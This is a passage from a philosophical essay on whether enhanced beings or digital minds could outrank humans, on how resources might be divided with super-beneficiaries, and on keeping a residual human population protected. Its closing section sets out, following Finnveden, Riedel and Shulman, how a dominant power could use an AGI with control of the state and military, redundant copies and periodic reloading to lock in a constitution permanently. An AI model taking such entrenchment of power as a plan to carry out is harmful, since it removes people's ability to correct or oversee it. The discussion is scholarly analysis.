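McMahan's figures imply weights between about 1.05 and 2. The doctors could kill the man to save one woman only if her life counted as much as a thousand ordinary lives. Higher status would therefore justify a one-for-one sacrifice only if the gap were enormous, or if it removed humans' special protection against killing and left them in something like the position of laboratory animals.

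McMahan concedes to Buchanan that strengthening existing abilities probably wouldn't raise anyone's status, but enhancement might also produce new abilities. Enhanced beings might directly experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than humans, who rely on empathy. They might also have a kind of free will that many people wrongly believe humans have.

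If free will were what raised persons above animals, humans who lacked it would never have been above them. The example of shared experience is more promising, though it is not obvious why better access to someone's pain should make the observer's own life count for more. McMahan admits that his speculations prove nothing, but he is suspicious of any theory that places the last important threshold just below humans, which he finds "too congenial to be true".

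### Agar's case against creating post-persons

Agar thinks post-persons are probably possible. He distinguishes strong thresholds, beyond which no improvement matters, from weak ones, beyond which moderate improvements make no difference but large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Students in the intermediate class vary in ability, but one who improves enough will move up. If personhood is a weak threshold, all present humans can be equals even if there is a class above them.

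Nobody can describe what would qualify a being for a higher moral status than humans have, and Agar argues that we should expect this. If a mental ability defines the higher status, anyone who fully understood that ability would already have it. He compares this to understanding a difficult mathematical proof, which means being able to carry out its main steps.

His positive argument is inductive. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Abilities can improve without limit beyond the human range, so it would be surprising if the series ended with persons. He compares the argument to the search for intelligent life on other planets, which extrapolates from one known example, while his argument extrapolates from three.

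Three examples are very few, and they may support Buchanan as much as Agar. Each step in the series comes with a new ability. Sentience separates animals from rocks, and reasoning separates persons from animals. The pattern gives no reason to expect that more of the same ability would lead to another step. Agar would have to assume that a higher step would bring an equally new ability.

He also thinks that humans should defer to sincere beings who reason much better than they do, as moderately talented students defer to better mathematicians. Deference is reasonable in mathematics, where the better mathematician usually gains nothing from the answer. Post-persons would gain a great deal from concluding that they outranked humans, and humans would have difficulty judging their sincerity. In DeGrazia's story, the post-persons disagree among themselves about their own status, so it would also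 be unclear which of them to believe.

Agar argues that nobody should create post-persons, even if it is possible. He assumes that they would treat humans exactly as morality requires, but the danger is that morality would then require less of them in how they treat humans. People now accept sacrificing a person only to prevent a catastrophe, in what he calls supreme emergencies. They don't accept it in "supreme opportunities", to gain a great benefit such as a cure from a lethal experiment, although they accept lethal experiments on monkeys for human benefit.

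Agar considers two explanations for why nobody may use persons in this way:

- Persons can reason practically. Humans would keep this ability after post-persons arrived, so they would keep their protection.
- Persons have the highest status of anyone involved. Humans would lose this position, and their protection with it, as soon as post-persons existed.

Agar prefers the explanation from highest status because people routinely let higher-status beings benefit at the expense of lower-status ones, as when they feed carrots to rabbits or use monkeys in medical research. On this explanation, the doctors might be entitled to take the man's organ, and researchers could use other humans to study diseases that humans and post-persons share. The victims would have no complaint against the post-persons but could have one against their creators. Agar concludes that people should avoid the risk, since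 nobody has a duty to create post-persons.

A Kantian can answer this well by pointing out that the man, unlike monkeys, can refuse an experiment by giving reasons. If people may use monkeys because monkeys can't do this, it makes no difference whether anyone ranks above the man. Agar's examples all involve victims who can't reason, so they don't show which explanation is correct.

### Douglas's reply and the distribution of immunity

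Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are probably possible but rejects the argument against creating them. Agar predicts that post-persons would leave humans worse off overall, as humans have left monkeys worse off. Douglas replies that humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. The proper comparison is therefore with a world where humans had always treated monkeys as morality requires, perhaps compensating them for any harm, and nobody knows whether monkeys would be worse off in that world. Buchanan likewise thinks that morally enhanced beings might solve many human problems and would understand why humans value running their own lives.

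Douglas adds that the gains to post-persons might outweigh a loss to humans. He imagines a world with all the present animals but no persons, and a godlike observer who can add persons. Adding them would make life worse for the animals, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. It is not clear that adding them would be wrong. If enhancement turned existing humans into post-persons, those humans would also benefit, since nobody could sacrifice them as easily as before.

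Douglas argues that humans might lose some immunity to permissible harm without the overall distribution of immunity getting worse. In an invented example, 100 people each have an immunity of 10 on some scale. Sixty become post-persons with an immunity of 20, and the other 40 fall to 5. The average rises from 10 to 14, but the lowest score halves, so anyone who gives priority to the worst-off would say the distribution had become worse.

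The average rises further as fewer people remain unenhanced. If 99 people became post-persons and only one stayed human at 5, the average would be 19.85. The smaller the residual population, the less its loss would count in the average. Its members would also bear a loss that benefited only others. Douglas's argument therefore reassures someone deciding whether to become a post-person more than someone who has decided to stay human.

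Terrill suggests preparing for the danger by strengthening protections for beings with lower moral status. A society that had stopped killing animals for minor benefits would have better principles to pass on to its successors. This precaution would protect humans only if the successors kept those principles, but people could take it without settling whether post-persons are possible.

### Institutions too complex for humans

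Successors could exclude humans from public life without claiming a higher status. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, notes that adults run political systems that small children and some people with cognitive disabilities can't understand. Most people think adults have a right to do this, even though these systems bar children from voting. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might have the same right to replace human institutions with their own. Humans would then have no effective part in the system that governed them.

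The philosopher Daniel Wikler, whom Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Future Incompetence*, explains how this could cost humans their civil rights. Someone with a mild intellectual disability may manage well on a farm but struggle in a city, because the majority has arranged the city to suit its own abilities. The majority then supervises that person and restricts their rights to protect them. Wikler thinks an enhanced majority would be entitled to do the same to people of ordinary intelligence. Even a human majority, like Silver's Naturals, could face this if the enhanced designed the institutions.

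On this argument, competence depends on a person's surroundings as well as on their mind. The man in the hospital may have managed his own affairs for twenty years, then become legally incompetent because contracts, medicine and money grew too complicated for him. A guardian who regarded him as an equal would never agree to the fatal operation, but could still choose his other treatment, sell his house and move him somewhere safer. Even if each decision were in his interests, he would have lost control of his life.

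*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* argues against Wikler's conclusion using classical liberalism, which gives great weight to individual liberty. The comparison with children is also limited because baseline humans would never grow into the new institutions. Unlike children, who never had the vote, they would also be losing institutions that they had built and could use.

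These differences suggest that successors who made human institutions obsolete would owe humans a workable replacement. The successors could keep a simpler legal system for human affairs and provide advisers to explain decisions made outside it. Humans on a reservation could then run their own schools, courts and hospitals, but they would still have little say in the successors' own decisions, including whether to continue the reservation.

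### Is there a reason to keep humankind in existence?

Suppose successors treat every living human well, but fewer and fewer humans want children. The last generation will die peacefully after long, happy lives. The successors could persuade some people to have children, or raise a new generation from stored embryos. They could also use the same resources to create beings with better lives. If they have duties only to living individuals, they have no obvious reason to prefer new humans to these other beings.

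The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the idea with Michelangelo's David. They imagine that he could have destroyed it and used the same rare material to make an even better statue of Eve. Cohen would keep David, because valuing the statue includes valuing that particular object and not only the amount of beauty in it.

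Cohen applies this to humans in two ways. He says humans have particular value as the valuable creatures they are, and personal value to other humans because "they are us". He would even keep some human faults, such as envy, as part of the whole.

Successors would share only part of this reason. A machine or an engineered person could recognise humans as valuable creatures, as a human can recognise the value of a whale. But "they are us" would give successors a reason only if they saw themselves as a continuation of humanity. Brain emulations would probably see themselves that way, at least at first.

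Pugh and colleagues object that only particular humans exist, not "humanity" in the abstract. People who haven't been born can't already have the value of existing things, so a reason to conserve what exists doesn't obviously extend to them. The same reasoning could favour extending the lives of present humans over having new ones. The successors might then satisfy Cohen by keeping the last generation of humans alive indefinitely, which might require enhancing them.

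A defender of Cohen could reply that humankind is an existing thing in its own right, as a college is. Cohen wanted to preserve All Souls College in Oxford, which has outlived all its early members, and he accepted that it could change as long as it remained recognisably the same institution. Pugh and colleagues use his example to distinguish changes that are consistent with a thing's history from changes that break with it. Humankind also has a continuous history, and letting humankind end would break that history more completely than any gradual change would. This reply is plausible, but it makes the reason to preserve humankind depend on shared history and culture as much as on unmodified bodies.

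Other explanations of Cohen's examples would give humankind weaker protection. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, holds that we have reason to conserve things because people are attached to them and breaking those attachments is painful. On that account, the reason to conserve humankind would disappear once nobody was attached to it. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that historical significance can explain many of Cohen's cases. Humans would have great historical significance as the species that began the civilisation, but good records and a museum might preserve much of that significance.

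Even if Cohen is right, his argument supports much less than most humans would want. A few thousand people could keep humankind in existence, even if they lived in a zoo. The argument doesn't show that they should have power, wealth or a good life, which they would have to claim as individuals. Cohen also held that justice always overrides the conservative bias, so successors would not be justified in forcing humans to have children, or keeping them in captivity, for the sake of the species.

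### Children who might want to leave

A residual population can last only if some of its children remain unmodified, and those children have not chosen to be holdouts. Cherry and Fan (2026) report in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity* that some supporters of enhancement think enhancement may be morally required to make up for unequal natural advantages. On that view, parents on a reservation might wrong a child by withholding enhancement, just as they might by refusing to let the child learn to read.

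Parents who choose a baseline life for their child have a reasonable defence. A human life has been good enough for billions of people, and an enhanced child might have little in common with its own family. The child can't consent to enhancement either, and might be unable to reverse it. Parents have to make some choices of this kind for their children. The case for allowing this one is strongest if the child can revisit it as an adult.

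To have a real choice about leaving, young people would need more than permission. They would need to know enough about the outside world to judge it, and the successors would have to admit them and pay for the enhancement, since their families probably couldn't. They should also be able to visit home. Terms as harsh as those of Moravec's escape clause would put heavy pressure on an 18-year-old to stay, whereas the Amish children in *Yoder* could at least go back to school later.

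*Weak transhumanism* describes a gradual route to radical enhancement in which some steps must happen before birth or in early childhood. If the important changes worked only then, an adult's right to leave would be worth much less. A law could keep the choice open by requiring parents to give every child a preparatory change, but that change would itself be an enhancement, so within a generation no child on the reservation would be a baseline human. The successors could avoid this conflict by developing methods that work on adults, and they would have good reason to do so if they had promised a right of exit.

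A real right of exit might still end the community. If each couple had two children and half of the children left, the community would shrink to less than a thousandth of its original size after ten generations. Making it harder to leave or telling children less about the outside world could help preserve humankind, but Cohen's ranking rules out both if the children have a just claim to leave. The successors could encourage larger families or make human life more attractive, though they would have to accept that humankind might end because its children chose to leave.

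The disagreement between Buchanan and Agar affects how much a child loses when parents refuse enhancement. If Buchanan is right, the child may miss centuries of life and many abilities but keeps the same rights as anyone else. If Agar is right, the child also remains in a class of beings whom others could sometimes justifiably kill for their own benefit. The parents would then need a much better justification for refusing, and the child would have a much stronger claim to a way to leave that class.

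## Dividing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries

Humans could lose nearly all the world's resources to digital minds even if every mind had the same moral status. The minds with more to gain would have the stronger claim, as with the engineered woman who needed the only dose of a cure. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) apply this reasoning to machines that can think and feel in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources.

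The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. He meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total wellbeing and so seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might build such beings. They argue that non-utilitarians would face the problem too, because most of them accept that greater need gives someone a stronger claim to public help.

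### How a machine could get more wellbeing from a resource

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways, of which these are the easiest to picture:

| Feature | Why a digital mind might have it | Effect on its claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap copies | Anyone with enough hardware can duplicate software exactly | Digital minds soon outnumber humans, and their combined claims grow |
| Fewer needs | It needs no food, housing or medical care | The same budget supports many more lives |
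| Speed | Electronic signals travel much faster than nerve signals | One more calendar year may give it thousands of years of experience |
| Longer-lasting pleasure | Designers could leave out boredom and most suffering | Each hour of its life contains more wellbeing |
| More intense pleasure | Designers need not copy the limits of human brains | It gains more from each good experience |

If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could instead keep ten digital minds alive for a year, using it for the digital minds would sustain 120 times as much life.

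The case for more intense pleasure is more speculative. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, but no single meal can add nearly as many. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, and a designer of super-beneficiaries could make their pleasures as strong as those pains.

The other four ways are easily satisfied wants, stronger wants, greater achievements or friendships, and a more efficient size of mind. Some matter only under particular theories of wellbeing. But having fewer needs and making copies that take few resources matter under almost any theory, so the overall conclusion doesn't depend on settling what wellbeing is.

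*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes the original paper for conflating a single being who outweighs a human with many beings who do so together. Easy copying adds claimants without giving any of them a stronger claim than a human has, while speed and intense pleasure can strengthen a single mind's claim. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who doubts that many small claims can together outweigh a large one.

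Large numbers of digital minds may also arrive before individual minds with a far greater capacity for wellbeing than a human's. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters, asking them to assume that a conscious AI exists by 2040. The median estimates implied that digital minds could match the combined capacity for wellbeing of a billion humans within five years. Most respondents doubted that individual minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity would contribute much within ten years. The sample probably overrepresented people who consider digital minds important, so these doubts are stronger evidence than the high estimates.

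### Basic income and votes

Digital minds could ruin humans by claiming benefits that many people already think everyone should have. Suppose a government pays ten billion humans a basic income of $20,000 a year, and 990 billion digital minds then qualify for it too. If the budget stays the same, each recipient gets $200 a year. A digital mind could live comfortably on that if it needed only $50 a year, but the humans would starve. Giving more money to those who benefit more from each dollar would be even worse for humans, since a dollar does more for a digital mind.

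Equal voting rights would also give digital minds control of taxes and property law. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that humans could avoid these results only by favouring themselves over minds of equal status, by limiting how fast digital minds reproduce, or both.

Humans have some precedent for favouring themselves. States spend far more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, and many people defend this by citing shared social ties. But a digital mind that worked as someone's adviser or assistant might have closer ties to that person than a stranger on another continent does. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that people have used similar arguments to justify racial oppression and cruelty to animals.

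### Three ways to divide everything

Shulman and Bostrom then compare three policies:

| Policy | Value to a total utilitarian | Value to an ordinary human |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | A small fraction of what is possible | The best outcome |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | The best outcome | Disastrous |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | About 99.99% of the best outcome | Perhaps 90% or more of the best outcome |

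The utilitarian figure follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a unit of resources produces *b* units of wellbeing in super-beneficiaries and *h* in humans. Compared with giving super-beneficiaries everything, the split produces:

(0.9999*b* + 0.0001*h*) / *b* = 0.9999 + 0.0001(*h*/*b*)

Since *h* is smaller than *b*, the result lies between 0.9999 and 1. If super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, giving everything to humans produces 0.1 per cent of the best total.

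The human figure depends on digital minds making civilisation enormously richer. If total resources grow by a factor of *G* and humans receive 0.01 per cent of them, humans end up with 0.0001*G* times what they have now. They break even when the total has grown 10,000-fold. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. So 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output would be two billion times what humanity uses today, and over 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

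Shulman and Bostrom give no formula for their estimate of 90 per cent. One way to test it is to suppose that human satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. If the number of humans stays the same, the split gives them this fraction of the gain they would get from having everything:

ln(0.0001*G*) / ln *G* = 1 − 4 / log<sub>10</sub> *G*

| Growth of the total (*G*) | Human wealth under the split, compared with today | Fraction of the possible gain |
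|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>4</sup> | The same | 0% |
| 10<sup>8</sup> | 10,000 times | 50% |
| 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> (the Sun's whole output) | 2 billion times | 70% |
| 4 × 10<sup>34</sup> (20 billion galaxies, each with 100 billion stars like the Sun) | 4 × 10<sup>30</sup> times | 88% |

On this scale the split would reach 90 per cent only if resources grew 10<sup>40</sup>-fold. The estimate therefore holds only if satisfaction levels off faster than a logarithm. That is plausible for baseline humans, who each have one body and think at one speed, but less so for people who could spend extra resources on thinking faster or living for millions of years.

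The split is most attractive before anyone knows who will win. If humans and super-beneficiaries each had an even chance of taking everything, each side could expect, on average, half the value of its best outcome. An agreement would give both far more than that without requiring either to change its moral views. Shulman and Bostrom add that a split protects against moral error, because whoever chose the policy might be wrong about whose wellbeing counts.

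Once super-beneficiaries exist and hold power, however, a strict utilitarian has a reason to break the agreement. In a civilisation of 10<sup>20</sup> digital minds, even a 0.01 per cent human share of the resources could instead support another 10<sup>16</sup> digital minds, more than a million times the present human population. To keep the agreement, the utilitarian would have to value keeping agreements or fear the consequences of breaking them.

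### If the total doesn't grow

Without growth, the split would be catastrophic for humans. World output is a little over $110 trillion a year, so 0.01 per cent of it would give eight billion people about $1.40 each a year.

Even with fast growth, humans could starve before their percentage share of resources was worth enough to live on. At today's rate, the economy would take 200 years to grow 10,000-fold. In Hanson's em economy, which doubles every month, it would take just over a year. Humans would therefore need a guaranteed minimum of food, energy and land until their share was worth more than that minimum.

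They might need that minimum permanently. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) raises the objection that a tiny share of an astronomical economy buys little if the growth is mostly in virtual goods while food remains scarce. Competition from other uses could then raise food prices until many people couldn't afford to eat. Humans whose share of wealth keeps shrinking would face a similar problem with land rents. A share of physical resources would be safer than an income of equal market value, since humans could grow their own food whatever its market price.

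### How other moral views judge the split

A prioritarian gives more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is. Whether this is enough to favour giving resources to humans depends on how much extra weight the worse-off receive. Suppose a human has a wellbeing of 10 and a digital mind has 10,000, and the next unit of resources would add 1 to the human's wellbeing or 1,000 to the digital mind's. If the moral value of a life rises with the square root of its wellbeing, giving the unit to the digital mind does about 32 times as much good. If it rises with the logarithm, the two choices are equally good. A prioritarian would choose the human only if they gave the worse-off even more weight than the logarithm does.

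The worst-off might also be digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favor deleting outdated minds and replacing them with newer ones, so huge numbers might die very young. A prioritarian could reasonably want to lengthen those lives before making comfortable humans richer.

Contractarianism, one kind of moral theory based on agreement, holds that fair terms reflect what each side could get by bargaining. Humans could claim a large share while they were powerful, but a residual population would have little to bargain with. Shulman and Bostrom object that the theory comes close to "might makes right" and offers no guidance to those who want to help the weak.

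A contractualist asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. In the best-known version, from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, people raise objections one at a time, and small objections from many people don't add up to a large one. A human who would starve has a stronger objection than any of a trillion minds who would each lose a second of pleasure. But one very fast mind that would lose 10,000 years of good life might have a stronger objection than the human. Contractualism therefore protects humans well against large numbers of digital minds, but less well against individual super-beneficiaries. It also doesn't support a human share of 0.01 per cent in particular, and would probably set the share by what a decent life requires.

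Someone who believes that humans own the future they create would see giving super-beneficiaries a share of its resources as an enormous gift or theft. Many moral theories treat giving away one's own property as generous but optional, and taking other people's property as wrong. Humans could avoid having to divide resources by never creating super-beneficiaries, just as Agar recommends not creating post-persons. Some philosophers hold that morality gives us reason to make people happy but no reason to create additional happy people. On that view, super-beneficiaries who are never created have no complaint.

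The ownership view is strongest for what humans have already built. It is weaker for what digital minds later earn, since parents don't own their adult children's wages, and weaker still for galaxies nobody has visited. An owner might reasonably keep Earth and its wealth while conceding most of space, which in practice could come close to the split.

### Children, copies and equal shares

Population growth could use up any fixed share. If humans held 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output and doubled their numbers every 20 years, as the Amish have, each person's energy would fall to today's level after about 620 years. Spreading into space would only delay the problem, because the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and a population that keeps doubling eventually outgrows that.

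Digital minds could multiply far faster than humans, so equal shares for every mind would reward whoever made the most copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what people would accept if humans had the same ability. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably ration births or require parents to set aside enough money for each child. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make each person share one vote with all their copies.

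The same rule could apply to resources. Someone who made 999 copies would have to divide one share into a thousand parts, so they would gain nothing by copying. An impartial version would also make human parents divide their share with their children. This would keep the total number of shares stable without treating machines worse than humans, but it would punish the copies and children for a decision they didn't make. A minimum for each individual would prevent the worst hardship, but it would require some limit on births and copying.

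The human share would also need a rule about who counts as human. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. An emulation of a human brain could therefore claim part of the human share. If it then copied itself a billion times, unmodified humans might become a tiny minority of those claiming the share. To keep it for themselves, they would have to argue that it exists to preserve an unmodified way of life, since the principle rules out arguing that emulations matter less.

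Copying would also strain the proposals in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), which defends adapting today's markets and democratic institutions to the far future instead of inventing radically new ones. The paper relies on democracy for peaceful redistribution, but the rules on copying would decide elections if one mind could become a billion voters.

### Trade between people who want different futures

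Recent work applies the logic of the three policies to moral disagreement in general. In the essay series *Better Futures*, partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that avoiding catastrophe is not enough, because most surviving civilisations would still miss most of the value they could have achieved. One of the joint essays, *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), argues that people probably won't agree on what the best future is, even with superintelligent advisers. It presents moral trade as more promising, in which people with different values exchange resources or promises so that each thinks the world has improved.

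In its main example, most people want a pleasant, recognisably human utopia and a minority wants the greatest total wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the minority could take every other galaxy humans can reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, because the majority's wants are easy to satisfy. Two groups that both wanted as many galaxies as possible, for incompatible purposes, would gain little from trade.

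MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should try to give a small fraction of all resources to values that are easily satisfied. This is the most direct support in the series for guaranteeing unmodified humans a share, since they need so little by cosmic standards. But it supports only a share large enough for them to live well.

In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which great futures keep recognisably human values, with the view that humans should make way for worthy successors. He thinks the two sides might be able to trade. A reservation would satisfy people who want humans to survive and flourish, but not those who think a galaxy run by machines has no value, even if humans nearby are doing well.

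Trade has two further weaknesses that affect humans directly. First, someone could extract concessions from people by threatening to do terrible things they want to prevent, and a residual population would make a useful hostage if some powerful successors were fond of it. Second, bargains depend on who has power when they are made, which gives humans a reason to settle their share early.

Another essay in the series, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, recommends delaying decisions about who gets space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. Humans could follow this advice and still reach an early agreement by securing a modest minimum first and leaving the rest of space undivided.

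Successors might also support humans jointly when none would do so alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can fill it with either simulations of themselves or a shared good that everyone values. Suppose a galaxy of simulations is worth 1 to its owner, and a galaxy of the shared good is worth 0.001 to each of the million. An owner who switched alone to the shared good would get 0.001 instead of 1, but if everyone switched, each would get 1,000. Humanity's survival could be a shared good of this kind, supported by many successors who each cared about it only slightly.

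MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn. They take this as a sign that wealth alone won't direct most spending towards the common good. Humans would need a much smaller share, though, of only 0.01 per cent.

*Stratified Utopia* proposes dividing resources by distance, with nearby ones going to ordinary human values and remote ones to more exotic projects. It puts the chance of this happening at about 5 per cent. The forecast assumes that ordinary and exotic values have comparable influence at the time of the division, which would not hold if humans were already a residual population.

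### Plans to share out the galaxies

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a plan in July 2026 that is much more generous to humans. It calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the plan's epilogue and a supplement describe auctions for galaxies. Everyone would receive claims on space that they could sell. A commenter on the group's announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, puts each person's claim at about a ten-billionth of everything within reach.

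On that figure, eight billion people would start with most of reachable space, far closer to giving humans everything than to Shulman and Bostrom's split. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, each person would get about two. Under the split, about 4,000 people would share each galaxy given to humans, or about 25 million stars per person.

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that people would sell their claims and end up as a permanent underclass, though a rich one by present standards. It compares the plan to Russia's privatisation after the Soviet Union collapsed, when citizens sold their shares in state companies cheaply and a few buyers gained control. The loss would matter because more energy would allow a longer life, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live roughly a thousand times as long as someone with one.

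This is a serious objection to the view that a small share is nearly as good as a large one, but it applies mainly to people who would use the energy to extend or speed up their minds. Baseline humans have less use for a second galaxy, but their children might want to become posthuman, and a family that had sold its claim could not give them an equal start.

The same essay offers two remedies. The law could forbid people to sell or pledge their share, which would prevent the kind of losses that followed allotment on American Indian reservations. Or governments could distribute only the nearest resources now and allocate the rest in later rounds. Later rounds would let people correct mistakes, but baseline humans would then compete against minds that had been improving themselves for centuries. Baseline humans would do better with a protected share from the first round.

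*On owning galaxies* rejects the whole discussion because human property rights may not survive superintelligence. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that news of a broken contract might take millions of years to arrive, so enforcement would be difficult even among willing parties. A small human share would be safer than a large one, because successors could gain a lot by robbing humans who owned most of the galaxies but almost nothing by taking the last 0.01 per cent of everything.

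## Whether a lasting guarantee for humans requires lock-in

Successors who at first see no profit in robbing humans may change into quite different beings over a million years. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues that competition could replace thinking, feeling beings with more efficient ones that have nothing people value, and that only a singleton could prevent this.

### Two ways competition could empty the future

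Bostrom argues against the belief that evolution has always led upwards and will continue to do so. He points out that a good record so far could be luck. Suppose life dies out on 99.9 per cent of planets before anyone there can ask whether evolution leads upwards. Everyone who asks would live on one of the other planets and look back on an unbroken rise.

In Bostrom's first scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", brain emulations copy themselves and engineers learn to separate mental abilities into modules that anyone can rent. An emulation saves money by renting arithmetic, then language, and finally a module that makes its personal decisions. Emulations that keep most of their own minds are less efficient, so the others gradually outcompete them. The result could be a technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom compares this society to a corporation, which matters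 only because of the people it serves. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans if the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are still conscious, but they have lost humour, love, art, sport and friendship. These pleasures helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, but in an economy of copied minds, constant drudgery might be more profitable.

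Play and art might survive as ways to show off, like a peacock's tail. Bostrom doubts it, because emulations don't need to attract mates and an auditor could inspect a mind directly instead of relying on displays. Lenders, for example, already trust bank statements more than expensive watches as evidence of wealth.

Baseline humans would be even less competitive than the emulations that kept their own minds, which could at least copy themselves and run faster. A human takes about twenty years to grow up, sleeps for a third of the day, and can't swap part of their brain for a better module without ceasing to be baseline.

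Bostrom distinguishes two ways a group can be outcompeted. It may run out of resources and die out, or it may survive indefinitely, perhaps at its original size, while its share of wealth and population keeps shrinking. The second case describes a residual population, and he considers it a disaster too, because the winners would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives.

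### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton would work

One remedy would be to stop ruthless competitors from appearing. Emulations could check every copy for errors, but new characters would still emerge as minds learned, grew and exchanged modules. Some people alive today would also gladly give up leisure to have more copies. A society static enough to prevent such competitors from appearing would be a "fossilized world", which Bostrom finds undesirable in itself.

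He prefers to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that enjoy life. He gives three reasons why a free market wouldn't protect such minds well enough. Stronger competitors might rob them, openly or by influencing governments. Their own descendants might stop caring about anything but growth. And if millions of people wanted such minds to survive, each might leave the others to pay for it.

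A single country that adopted the subsidy would grow more slowly than countries without it, so the same competition would continue between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, which has no outside rivals, could sustain the policy. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that included its own enforcement.

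This argument is much weaker for a small human population than for beings who want most of the future. Suppose again that competitors' wealth grows by 10 per cent a year and human wealth by 9 per cent. A government taxes the competitors' wealth at a yearly rate τ and gives the proceeds to humans, to keep the human share of all wealth at *h*. The two growth rates must then be equal:

0.10 − τ = 0.09 + τ(1 − *h*)/*h*, which gives τ = 0.01*h*

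If humans own half of everything, the tax is 0.5 per cent a year. If they own 0.01 per cent, it is one millionth a year, and competitors who paid it would take almost 700,000 years to fall to half the wealth of otherwise identical rivals who didn't. In an economy that doubled every month, with human wealth growing a tenth more slowly, this would take about 8,000 years. Small differences in skill or luck would matter far more. Competition would therefore threaten humans mainly by changing what their protectors wanted, or by bringing to power someone who had never promised them anything.

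Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* is more pessimistic. Sotala compares the future to a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman gave a strand of viral RNA the raw materials it needed to copy itself. After 74 generations, it had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because shorter strands copied themselves faster. Sotala thinks technology will likewise remove the constraints that make human traits useful, and he expects a singleton to fail as well. But Spiegelman's RNA only had to reproduce. An economy full of difficult problems might reward complicated minds, and Bostrom acknowledges that the most efficient bundle of abilities could be roughly human-sized. Bostrom doesn't claim that either of his scenarios is the likely outcome.

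Bostrom also considers what would happen if nobody planned a singleton and minds fought over resources. Coalitions might recruit undecided minds, and mind-scanning might make their alliances permanent. Some minds that enjoyed life could end up safe in the winning alliance, which would also be a kind of singleton. Baseline humans would have little to offer a coalition, so they would need to join early.

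### An authority that never changes its mind

Any protector that might change its mind is very likely to do so eventually. If the risk of this is 1 per cent per century, the protection has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 100,000. The risk would have to be below one in 1.4 million per year for the protection to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

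A reservation meant to last a million years needs an authority that almost never changes its policy, which is a form of lock-in. Such an authority could protect humans for all that time, but it could also keep them in misery, and nobody could correct a mistake in its instructions. Bostrom concedes that putting one decision-maker in charge of the whole world, as a singleton would, increases the risk of oppression that is global and permanent.

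Until recently, writers had little more than intuition to support the idea that such stability was possible. An essay called *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* admitted that its author's earlier case for societies stable for billions of years was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman then made a fuller case in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a human can. MacAskill restates their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power that wanted to make a constitution permanent could:

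1. build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal;
2. give it control of the state, or make every military and police machine obey the constitution;
3. store copies of it in many places, so that no accident could destroy them all;
4. reload the original from time to time to check that the working versions still had the same goal.

The last step deals with gradual drift, which human institutions have never managed to prevent. MacAskill compares this step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to rule on what the American constitution means.

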